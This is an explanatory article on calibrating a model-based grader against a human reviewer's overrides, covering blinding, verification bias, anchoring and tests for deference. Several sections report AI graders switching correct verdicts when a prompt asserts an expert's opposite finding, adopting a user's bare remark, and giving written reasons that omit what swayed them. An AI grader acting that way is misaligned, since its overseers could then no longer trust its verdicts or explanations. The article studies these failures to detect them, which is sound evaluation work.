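# Calibrating a model-based grader against human overrides on a pilot set, and revising its rubric from the disagreements

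## What is a model-based grader, and why does a person first judge a small set in full?

A model-based grader, also called an LLM judge, autograder or autorater in research papers, is a language model that judges another system's output by a written set of criteria, the *rubric*. Developers and outside evaluators use such graders when they have far more outputs than people can read. Before they let the grader work alone, they test it on a *pilot set*, a small number of items that a person, the *reviewer*, also judges one by one. Each case in which the reviewer replaces the grader's verdict with a different one is recorded as an *override*. Developers and evaluators use the overrides to decide whether the grader can judge the remaining thousands of items (the *full run*) and what has to change in the rubric before it does.

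### What the grader receives and returns

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares five ways of building a grader. The simplest is a single prompt with a fixed instruction and scoring scale, and slots for each item's question and response. This design cut the average scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, more than any of the elaborate designs.

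A rubric for a chatbot that answers medical questions might have one rule, that a cited source must support each medical claim. The grader receives the instruction, the rule, perhaps a few worked examples, the user's question and the chatbot's reply. It also needs the text of the cited sources to check the claims against. It returns "pass" or "fail", often with a short reason.

Verdicts can be finer than that. In *Long-Form Tasks* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2024), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had a grader score laboratory plans from 0 to 10. The grader went up the rubric level by level and stopped at the first requirement that the plan missed. It graded each plan ten times, and they reported the median to limit the effect of stray scores. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends also allowing the verdict "Unknown" when the grader lacks the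 information to decide.

A language model can make judgments that ordinary code can't, and make them faster and more cheaply than a person. Code grades quickly and reproducibly, but it rejects valid answers that come in an unexpected form, and string matching can't determine whether a journal article supports a claim about a drug. A doctor can, but is slow and expensive. Dev and colleagues found that their best grader was more than a thousand times faster and cheaper than even nonexpert human graders, with similar accuracy in several cases. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a grader labelled about 143,616 claims from 12 models, and a person labelled 400 of them.

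A model-based grader's verdicts can be wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) cites the view that "rubric-level judging remains far from solved", even for strong models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a rubric can be improved without human labels, by revising it where several graders disagree. It used five graders from three providers, and an editor model rewrote the most contested parts of each rubric. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement with the experts showed no detectable change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria that the researchers had set beforehand. Graders can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts, so a person has to supply verdicts too.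 NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Three jobs called "calibrating"

People use the word "calibrating" for three different jobs, and it helps to keep them apart.

They may mean checking the grader: collect human verdicts, compare them with the grader's, report how often the two match. Potato's *Judge Calibration*, a workflow in a program for labelling data, does this and leaves the grader's prompt as it was. (Potato also reports whether a grader's confidence tracks its accuracy, which statisticians call calibration too.)

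Calibrating a grader may mean changing the rubric or the prompt until the grader's verdicts match the human ones. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 items by hand and revised a grading prompt against those labels, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. It then tested the prompt on 108 items not used in the tuning. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Another model, Kimi, held steady (0.712, then 0.711) and became the grader. Testing only on the original 540 items would have badly overrated DeepSeek.

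Calibrating can also mean correcting the grader's totals without changing the grader. If a pilot shows what share of failures the grader misses and how often it raises a false alarm, a formula can turn its raw failure count into a better estimate of the true one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a formula from diagnostic testing. This improves the total but corrects none of the individual verdicts, which matters a good deal if someone acts on them.

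### The steps of a pilot

The first step is to draw items from the same pool as the full run and set some aside as *held-out items*, which nobody uses to write or choose a rubric change. For tuning prompts and similar settings, NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 per cent of items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation. A plain random draw may contain very few failures, so teams often enrich the sample with likely failures. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), where graders checked whether sources supported an AI search tool's claims, each human annotator received a sample balanced between claims one grader had marked supported and claims it had marked unsupported.

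Next, the grader and the reviewer each judge every item using the same rubric and material. Ideally, the reviewer gives a *blind verdict*, one made before seeing the grader's. Potato, which draws 200 items by default, stores the grader's labels separately so that the annotator cannot see them. The annotator in *The Personalization Mirage* did not see the grader's reasoning or the name of the model under test either. Blinding guards against anchoring, in which a suggested verdict sways the reviewer. With blinding, overrides are the disagreements someone finds afterward by comparing the two sets of verdicts.

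For each override, the log should record the item, both verdicts, both reasons, and the versions of the rubric and the grader. Reviewers often find it tedious to write down their reasons, but diagnosis depends on them. The same pair of verdicts can result from a grader misreading the source, a rule that two careful readers interpret differently, or a tired reviewer. Pencharz and colleagues traced a common disagreement to a single requirement in their rubric, that a genetic-engineering plan name its vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene. The grader accepted generic vectors, while the experts, who followed the rubric closely, did not. Pencharz and colleagues saw two possible remedies, which were to delete the requirement if the experts agreed that it was unnecessary, or to state in the rubric that a generic vector is incorrect.

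The team would record either change as an *amendment*, with its date and the cases that prompted it. NAAIMES likewise asks evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected results. The grader then judges again under the new wording, and the team checks the held-out items to see whether the change helps on cases that nobody had in mind when writing it. If it does, the team freezes the rubric and the model version and uses the grader for the full run. If not, the team goes back to the log. After release, Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient for a robust system.

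### An example with 200 replies

In the medical chatbot example, with invented numbers, the pilot set holds 200 replies. The person who drew it deliberately included a larger share of failures than the full run contains. The reviewer fails 40 replies and passes 160. The grader fails 28 of the 40 replies the reviewer failed and 12 of the 160 the reviewer passed.

| | Grader fails | Grader passes | Total |
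|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer fails | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Reviewer passes | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

That makes 24 overrides. Twelve are misses, where the grader let an unsupported claim through, and 12 are false alarms, where it failed a reply the reviewer found sound. *Sensitivity* is the share of the reviewer's failures that the grader also fails, here 28/40, or 70 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of the reviewer's passes that the grader also passes, here 148/160, or 92.5 per cent. Papers differ on which verdict counts as positive. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as positive, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here.

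The grader and the reviewer each failed 40 replies, so comparing only the totals would hide that the grader missed three in ten of the bad replies. The totals match only because of this set's mix of good and bad replies. In the full run, where failures are rarer, the same grader would have more false alarms than missed failures.

Now suppose that the reviewer is short of time and checks only the 40 replies that the grader failed. The reviewer finds 28 sound verdicts and 12 false alarms, and concludes that the grader is too strict. The 12 misses are among the 160 replies that the reviewer did not check. On the checked replies alone, the grader caught all 28 failures, an apparent sensitivity of 100 per cent, and passed none of the 12 good replies, an apparent specificity of zero. The first figure is far too high and the second far too low. An amendment based on this log would make the grader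 more lenient, when it already passes 12 bad replies.

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, the study overestimates sensitivity and underestimates specificity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. In that paper's simulations, statistical corrections were inadequate when the data contained few false negatives.

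Pencharz and colleagues ran a one-sided check of this kind. They asked two experts to regrade five plans per task, all of which the grader had called feasible, because feasible plans were the ones with serious implications. On a task about genetically modifying petunias, the experts downgraded more than 70 per cent of the plans, which is good evidence that the grader was lenient. The check could not show whether the grader had also scored good plans too low. They expected such cases, since a valid method that the rubric does not list earns a low score.

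### Older practice in essay marking and content analysis

Examiners faced the same problem of scale long before language models. In December 1963 about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board's English Composition Test, and 145 readers marked the essays the following week. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) assessed the reliability of that marking from 125 papers.

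Some testing programmes also began to hold a trial scoring first. Subject experts compared real student papers with the scoring guide, revised the guide, and picked out papers to train the scorers. These reference papers, called anchor papers, show what each score looks like in practice. In a 2005 rating guide from the New York State Education Department (NYSED), raters study the rubric and the anchor papers, score five practice papers individually, and discuss the scores until they feel confident enough to start.

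The word "calibration" was used there too. Braun (1986), in *Calibration of Essay Readers*, ran an experiment during live scoring to find out how much each source of variation contributed to unreliable marks. Braun and Wainer (1989), in *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics*, adjusted readers' ratings so that a grade would depend less on who read the essay and when.

Retesting on the same items can give a misleading pass. Florida required its scorers to qualify on a set of papers. According to the *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*, which covers the 2012 test, candidates who narrowly missed the standard were retested on largely the same papers, a practice the report advises the state to reconsider. Someone who qualifies that way may have learned the papers rather than the standard. Similarly, a revised rubric that passes on the items that prompted the revision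 may fit only those items.

Double coding comes from content analysis, the social-science practice of sorting texts into categories by a written codebook. A second person codes part of the material without seeing the first person's codes, to test whether someone else can apply the codebook and get similar results. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses this check alongside a newer one, comparing a model-based grader with a person. One expert labelled 320 chatbot replies, and a second expert labelled 100 of them blind. On one category, the outcome of a disputed claim, chance-corrected agreement was 0.52 between grader and expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Without the second expert, 0.52 would have looked like the result of a weak grader, but the similar agreement between the experts suggests that the category is hard to judge.

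### What one reviewer's verdicts can stand for

Only one person reviewed the 200 replies, so the verdicts show only how that person applied the rubric to these replies at the time. A team may want exactly that if the reviewer is the clinician who decides what the chatbot may say. The grader's task is then to reproduce that clinician's decisions, and a sensitivity of 70 per cent means it catches 70 per cent of the replies the clinician would fail.

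Dev and colleagues caution that human graders also make errors, so the *reference verdict*, the one treated as correct when scoring the model-based grader, may be wrong.

They also cannot represent what other qualified people would decide. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) had two physicians apply medical rubrics to the same 911 items and measured agreement by balanced F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final verdicts, which were set after a further judgement settled disagreements. Some of that gap is automatic, because when two physicians disagree on a pass-or-fail verdict, the final one must match one of them. Still, a grader that copied either physician perfectly would have scored only 0.756 against the other. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), the same grader scored 0.844 against one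 group of physicians and 0.808 against another, across 82,500 rubric decisions.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) is the closest real counterpart to the invented example. It tested a grader that judged whether sources supported medical statements. Across 284 statement-source pairs, the grader matched the doctors' consensus 88.0 per cent of the time, and the doctors matched each other 85.2 per cent of the time on average. The grader in the 200-reply pilot also agrees with its reviewer on 88 per cent of items (176 of 200), but the pilot has no second reviewer, so we can't tell whether another doctor would have agreed with the first more often than the grader did.

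## Should the reviewer see the grader's verdict first?

The 24 overrides in the 200-reply example came from comparing the grader's verdicts with those of a reviewer who hadn't seen them. In many review tools, the reviewer instead sees the grader's verdict first and then accepts or changes it. A short list of overrides could then mean either that the grader judges well or that the reviewer went along with its verdicts.

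Suppose the reviewer in the example had worked this way and had let half of the 24 disputed verdicts stand, six misses and six false alarms. The grader's figures would all improve, even though the grader itself had not changed.

| | Reviewer judges blind | Reviewer sees the grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail the reply | 28 | 34 |
| Only the reviewer fails it | 12 | 6 |
| Only the grader fails it | 12 | 6 |
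| Both pass it | 148 | 154 |
| Agreement | 88% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 85% |

The reviewer's lapses may not be split so evenly between false alarms and misses. A reviewer who corrected all 12 false alarms but accepted all 12 misses would also produce 94 per cent agreement. The grader's sensitivity would then appear to be 100 per cent, because the record would contain no replies that the grader passed and the reviewer failed.

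### How far suggestions moved annotators' labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned, such as an employer's influence on health decisions or mistrust of the vaccine. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

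A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, each in a different form:

- a list of "suggested tags" under the excerpt
- the same list, with a note that the tags came from AI
- the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list test twice, once with suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, and once with GPT-4's suggestions on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

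They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given theme, *precision* is the share of the excerpts labelled by the model that the people also labelled. *Recall*, the counterpart of sensitivity, is the share of the excerpts labelled by the people that the model also labelled. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either proportion is low. In the 200-reply pilot, with "fail" as the label, precision and recall are both 28/40, so F1 is 0.70. When the reviewer can see the grader's verdicts, both become 34/40 and F1 becomes 0.85.

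GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The control group's majority labels included 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions, while those of the assisted groups included 81 to 87 per cent, depending on the display. The control group labelled "Basing decisions on data" as a reason for health decisions in 4 of 200 excerpts, and annotators who saw GPT-4's list did so in 19, enough to change what a researcher would conclude about the community.

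Suggestions didn't save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would. Annotators spent about 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups also felt more confident and failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as the control group, so a team that monitored only confidence and attention would not have noticed a problem.

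The experiment had no expert labels, so some of the shift may have been an improvement. Even so, 0.79 would not be an independent measure of GPT-4, because GPT-4 had helped produce the labels it was compared with. The size of the effect may be different in a medical pilot, because the annotators were crowdworkers, the themes were subjective enough that unassisted people often disagreed about them, and the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would anchor less.

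### Newer models, practised raters and experts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a newer system, an AI fact-checker, and tested it on 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini models. They knew the correct verdict for each sentence. The fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and individual crowdworkers were right 75.1 per cent of the time.

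They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared each group with an unassisted one. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5 per cent of the time.

When the grader was right, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning were 84 to 86 per cent accurate, compared with 71.3 per cent for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than the unassisted raters, who scored 61.5 per cent. The same happened when raters saw a verdict with a confidence score. Showing only the verdict had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The grader's explanation may therefore sway a reviewer more than its verdict does. On-screen warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent the over-reliance.

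Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without a verdict or reasoning, was the only display that helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this display, raters' accuracy was 79.3 per cent on the sentences the fact-checker got right and 64.0 per cent on those it got wrong.

Seeing the grader's verdict can make even skilled reviewers less accurate. When Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of raters, the raters had become more practised and reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on the whole set without help. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. Wrong suggestions could do more harm to these raters because they were now more often right on their own.

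Neither experiment tested specialists, so the results for practised crowdworkers may not hold for doctors. Specialists have, however, done blind checks. For *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate computer break-ins, a security expert graded ten agent runs on each of 60 checkpoints, using the same rubric as three model-based graders but without seeing their results. Agreement with the graders was 0.94 on a weighted form of kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Anchoring can't explain this agreement, because the expert hadn't seen the graders' scores. If the expert had seen them, the same figure would have been much harder to interpret. High agreement is therefore not suspicious in itself, at least on a task with clear checkpoints.

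### Which errors reviewers let stand

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants each check ten greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen gave each figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong.

Participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as a confused digit, and about 77 per cent of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that could be seen only by applying the task's definitions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

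No group worked without suggestions, so the 31 per cent may reflect difficulty as much as anchoring. Either explanation is a problem for a team that wants to improve a rubric, because disagreements about how to apply a rule are the most likely to call for an amendment. Suppose half of the 24 disputed verdicts in the pilot come from misread figures and half from misapplied rules. A reviewer with roughly these catch rates would record about ten overrides for misreadings and four for misapplied rules. The team would conclude that the grader's main fault is misreading figures and that the rubric is mostly fine.

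Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures than the others did. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A review tool that requires a written reason only for overrides creates the same incentive to agree. If the reviewer gives a short reason with every verdict, agreeing takes as much work as overriding.

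A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, so early errors by a grader may not make its reviewer more watchful. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. A team could look for sceptical reviewers, but hiding the verdict is simpler.

### Blind first, then reveal

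One good reason to show the reviewer the grader's verdict at some point is that people overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling work at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Annotators read short texts in 11 languages and marked what each revealed about its speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian.

Gao and colleagues compared the original human labels with a revised set. For eight of the nine attributes, the labels annotators assigned were nearly always right (precision above 0.9), but annotators often missed about half the texts that deserved the label (recall about 0.5). One missed text was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a model had correctly identified.

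The recall figures probably overstate the problem. The sample included extra cases where a model and the original annotators disagreed, and the team had revised its guidelines since the original annotation, widening some definitions. Still, a doctor reading a long reply with a dozen medical claims can easily miss the one that lacks support. If the grader fails the reply and identifies that claim, the doctor has a reason to look again.

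Gao and colleagues hide the model's output until annotators have made their first judgments, then reveal it. This keeps the annotators' first verdicts independent and still lets the team catch oversights.

Agreement should still be calculated from the reviewer's first verdicts, made before seeing the grader's. Suppose that, after the reveal, the medical reviewer finds that 4 of the grader's 12 apparent false alarms were real failures, and changes those verdicts from pass to fail. Agreement then rises from 88 to 90 per cent (180 out of 200). The reviewer looks again only where the two verdicts differ, so every change raises agreement, while an unsupported claim that both overlooked stays unnoticed. The final verdicts may well be more accurate, but deciding who was right requires a separate judgement of the disputed items.

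The grader should not see the reviewer's verdict either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether a randomly chosen earlier score shifts the score a grader gives.

### Other ways to arrange the review

*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool, developed at Singapore's government technology agency, that shows reviewers the grader's suggested labels and highlighted claims before they decide. Reviewers have to choose a label from the rubric and can't just click "approve". This is meant to reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

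Tan and colleagues did not test whether it does so; their three-week trial with eight users concerned usability. The evidence from Schroeder and colleagues is discouraging, because annotators who saw a plain list of suggestions adopted most of them, even though they also had to choose every label themselves.

The consequences could be serious, because Kaleidoscope uses the reviewers' labels to decide which graders may score automatically. A grader qualifies if its F1, averaged over the possible verdicts, is above 0.5. A rise like GPT-4's from 0.47 to 0.79 would qualify a grader without any improvement in its judgement, although the two averages are not calculated in exactly the same way.

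Another arrangement gives the reviewer two conflicting outputs. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, had pairs of models transcribe entries from French medical directories published between 1887 and 1906. The system accepted a transcription if the pair agreed; otherwise, a person saw both versions beside the page image and decided. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept or reject, but did not compare it with showing the person only one suggestion.

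Jain and colleagues tried something similar in one of their displays, which showed raters two versions of the fact-checker's output arguing for opposite verdicts. The raters did not over-rely on either version, but they were no more accurate than raters without help, possibly because they ignored both.

Both outputs can also be wrong. In one of Yi's entries, the models offered "Taitbout" and "Taihout". The reviewer chose the first, but the reference transcription had "Taibout". A second pair of models had agreed on "Taitbout", so no person checked that pair's output.

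The bigger weakness for a pilot is that a reviewer who sees only the replies on which two graders disagree will never log the errors they share. Yi did have a person check 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models agreed, and the check found no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate in those fields could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

A third possibility is to show the evidence without the verdict, as in the display that worked best for Jain and colleagues. In the medical example, the reviewer would see the passages that the grader took from the cited article, but not the grader's verdict. This could save a lot of searching, but it could also mislead the reviewer if the passages come from the wrong part of the article, so the reviewer needs the full article as well.

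### Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors

Some teams can't hide the verdict, perhaps because their software always displays it. They can still measure how often their reviewer catches mistakes by planting wrong verdicts, as Beck and colleagues did. The team takes replies whose right verdict it has already settled, shows the reviewer the opposite verdict as if it were the grader's, and counts how often the reviewer overrides it.

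Suppose the team plants 20 wrong verdicts and the reviewer catches 10, a catch rate of 50 per cent. The 12 genuine overrides in the log then suggest about 24 warranted ones (12/0.5), which is the true number in the example.

That estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted verdicts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent, which corresponds to 16 to 44 warranted overrides. The planted errors also have to resemble the grader's real ones. A team that plants only obvious slips might measure a catch rate near 80 per cent even though its reviewer catches far fewer misapplied rules. A low rate also does not show why the reviewer missed the errors, so the team can give the same replies to a comparable reviewer who does not see the grader's verdicts. If that reviewer misses the problems too, the replies are hard to judge.

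The planted verdicts have to come out of the log before anyone calculates agreement, since they are not the grader's own.

### What the log must hold

If the reviewer sees the grader's verdict at any stage, the log has to record the reviewer's first and final verdicts on each reply separately. Each verdict needs its own reason and a note of what the reviewer had already seen when giving it. The note should specify whether that was a bare verdict, a verdict with reasoning or a set of quotations, because these had different effects in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

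Two invented entries show why the record should include the reviewer's blind verdict and the reason for any change, as well as the final verdict. In the first, the reviewer passes a reply blind, then sees that the grader failed it and why. The reviewer changes the verdict to fail, noting that the reply's last paragraph gives a dose that the cited article doesn't mention. In the second, the reviewer fails a reply blind, sees that the grader passed it, and changes the verdict to pass, writing "grader is probably right". If only final verdicts were recorded, both replies would count as agreement. The full entries show that the reviewer corrected an oversight in the first case but deferred to the grader in the second without pointing to anything in the reply.

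## How do overrides show whether the grader agrees with the reviewer or defers?

Either the grader or the reviewer can defer to the other. Suppose the team takes the 24 disputed replies from the 200-reply pilot, adds the reviewer's verdict to each prompt, and runs the grader again. If the grader now returns the reviewer's verdict on 22 of them, agreement rises from 88 to 99 per cent (198 of 200 replies). The grader may have found something it missed the first time, or it may have copied the verdict from the prompt.

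The grader *agrees* with the reviewer when it reaches the same verdict independently. It *defers* when it gives a verdict because the reviewer gave it, whether or not the reply supports that verdict. Both produce matching verdicts, so the team can only tell them apart in cases where the reviewer's stated verdict differs from the one the grader gives on its own. Every override is such a case. Rerunning the 176 replies on which the two already matched would not help, because the grader would return the same verdicts whether it copied the reviewer or judged for itself.

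### Who saw whose verdict

What a match can show depends on what each party had seen before judging.

| | Reviewer judged blind | Reviewer saw the grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grader judged blind | A match is independent agreement | The reviewer may have anchored, but the grader can't have deferred |
| Grader saw the reviewer's verdict | The grader may have deferred, but the reviewer's verdict is independent | Either may have followed the other, so a match is weak evidence |

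The grader and the reviewer cannot have deferred to each other in the original 88 per cent, because each judged without seeing the other's verdict. They may still share mistakes.

Conversations usually belong in the bottom right cell, because the reviewer reads the grader's verdict and objects, and the grader then responds to the objection. In that case, only first verdicts that the reviewer and the grader each gave before seeing the other's can show independent agreement.

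### How a reviewer's verdict reaches the grader

Teams don't always know what their grader's input includes. A rebuttal typed into a chat window is hard to overlook, but the input can also contain a verdict in a leftover data field, in worked examples, or in a note that cites an expert.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested how an earlier label in the prompt affects a model's judgment, using 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled every message, and an older classifier had got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of the misclassified messages when it judged them without the old label, but only 11.3 per cent when the prompt included the wrong label and an attempt number. The researchers then attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without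 a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them. A warning to disregard such data reduced these changes to 7 of 163. A similar warning did not help in a separate test with numerical scores, so it is safer to leave the old label out of the prompt.

The verdicts in worked examples are about other items, so a grader can't copy them, but the share of passes among them can still affect how often it passes answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, four examples of accepted or rejected answers and had it judge the same 200 answers to questions about videos. Human annotators accepted 56.5 per cent of those answers. The grader accepted about 55 per cent after balanced examples, 58 per cent when three of the four examples were rejections, and 86 per cent when three were acceptances. Its chance-corrected agreement with the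 annotators was no better in the last case. Only one set of examples had mostly acceptances, and its mix of question types was also different, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Even so, a team that pastes its overrides into the prompt as examples should check how many of them are passes.

The claimed source of a verdict matters too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 records of failed work by AI agents, tools to inspect that work, and a list of possible faults. They then added a note stating that someone had already found the listed faults. The grader now marked 80 per cent of the faults it had left unmarked without the note if the note cited a domain expert, 69 per cent if it cited a reviewer, and 38 per cent if it cited an earlier model-based grader. Wording made a larger difference. When every note cited an expert, the grader marked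 46 to 65 per cent of the previously unmarked faults if the note asserted them, and 22 to 24 per cent if the note asked it to check for them. A reviewer who wants a second look from the grader should therefore write "check whether the article supports this dose" rather than "the article doesn't support this dose".

The grader's own explanation may not reveal whether it agreed or deferred. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving the date of an answer changed graders' verdicts, although the graders rarely mentioned the dates in their written reasons. Writing "I defer to the reviewer" does reveal deference, but a grader may also defer without mentioning the reviewer.

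### Tests for deference

The simplest test is to delete every trace of the reviewer's verdict from the prompt and run the grader again. Suppose the grader matched the reviewer on 190 of 200 items when each prompt contained the reviewer's label. If it matches on 176 without the label, the label probably accounted for the other 14.

Some verdicts change on a rerun anyway. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured this for nine models by repeating requests, adding random characters, and swapping the order of two arguments. Depending on the model, 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts changed, equivalent to 4 to 18 in a pilot of 200. The team should therefore run each prompt several times, with and without the label, and compare the majority verdicts.

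A rerun can show that the grader's verdict depends on the reviewer's, but not whether the grader responds only to good corrections. To test that, the team tells the grader about two kinds of override. A *true override* comes from the log, where the grader passed a reply and the reviewer failed it. For a *false override*, the team picks a reply on which the two independently agreed and tells the grader that the reviewer gave the opposite verdict. A grader that judges by the reply should often switch its verdict after a true override and rarely after a false one.

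Here are two invented graders, each tested on 24 overrides of each kind.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches after a true override | 22 of 24 (92%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Switches after a false override | 20 of 24 (83%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Difference | 8 points | 62.5 points |

If the team had tried only true overrides, Grader A would have looked better, matching the reviewer on 198 of the 200 replies against 194 for Grader B. But the false overrides show that Grader A switches almost as often when the correction is wrong, so its 22 switches on true overrides are poor evidence that it agreed with the reviewer. Grader B switched on three false overrides, barely more than a rerun might produce by chance. The rates are rough with only 24 replies, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for false overrides don't overlap (about 64 to 93 per cent for Grader A and 4 to 31 per cent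 for Grader B).

Grader B also kept its verdict on six true overrides. It may have failed to change a wrong verdict, or the reviewer may have been wrong about those replies. The test can't distinguish between the two.

True and false overrides must differ only in whether they are correct. In the pilot, 12 true overrides call for changing the grader's verdict from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass, so the false ones should be split the same way. Direction matters because Brown and colleagues found that, on four of their five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. If only the true overrides come with the reviewer's explanation, Grader B might be responding to the presence of an explanation. The team can first test overrides without explanations, then repeat the test with explanations of similar length for both kinds.

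### What happened when researchers challenged models

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, ran a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, one of them medical. They collected answers from eight models, then challenged each model with a different answer that another model had given to the same question. They chose the pairs of answers so that each model's first answer was right about half the time. The challenge worked like a false override when the first answer was right and like a true one when it was wrong.

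They presented the challenge in several ways. In one, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate. In others, a user raised the second answer as an objection. These are the averages for the eight models:

| How the other answer appeared | Adopted when wrong | Adopted when right |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the first answer | 31% | 56% |
| As a user's rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
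| As a user's remark, such as "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |

Overall, models adopted the other answer 43.6 per cent of the time when it was presented side by side with their own and 56.1 per cent of the time when it came as a reasoned rebuttal, even though the reasoning was the same. One model, GPT-4o mini, adopted it more often side by side. Models adopted the other answer most often, 84.5 per cent of the time, when it came as a bare remark, and these results look much like Grader A's.

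A more formal message also gave only the answer, but asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis. It succeeded just 24.1 per cent of the time. The models may have taken "The answer should be C" as an instruction. Adding reasoning to the formal message made it more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Models gave up a right answer 16 per cent of the time without reasoning, 34 per cent with half of it and 45 per cent with all of it.

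Kim and Khashabi recommend correcting a model by starting a new session and asking it to evaluate both positions. For a disputed reply, a team could give the grader its own explanation and the reviewer's without saying whose is whose. This doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, since the models still chose the wrong answer over their own correct one 31 per cent of the time.

These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, working from text alone. Newer graders with tools to check the work have the same weakness. In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues had four graders decide whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving records into a database. Each grader judged every item three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then added a note saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and repeated the three runs. The datasets' own checks determined which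 verdicts were correct.

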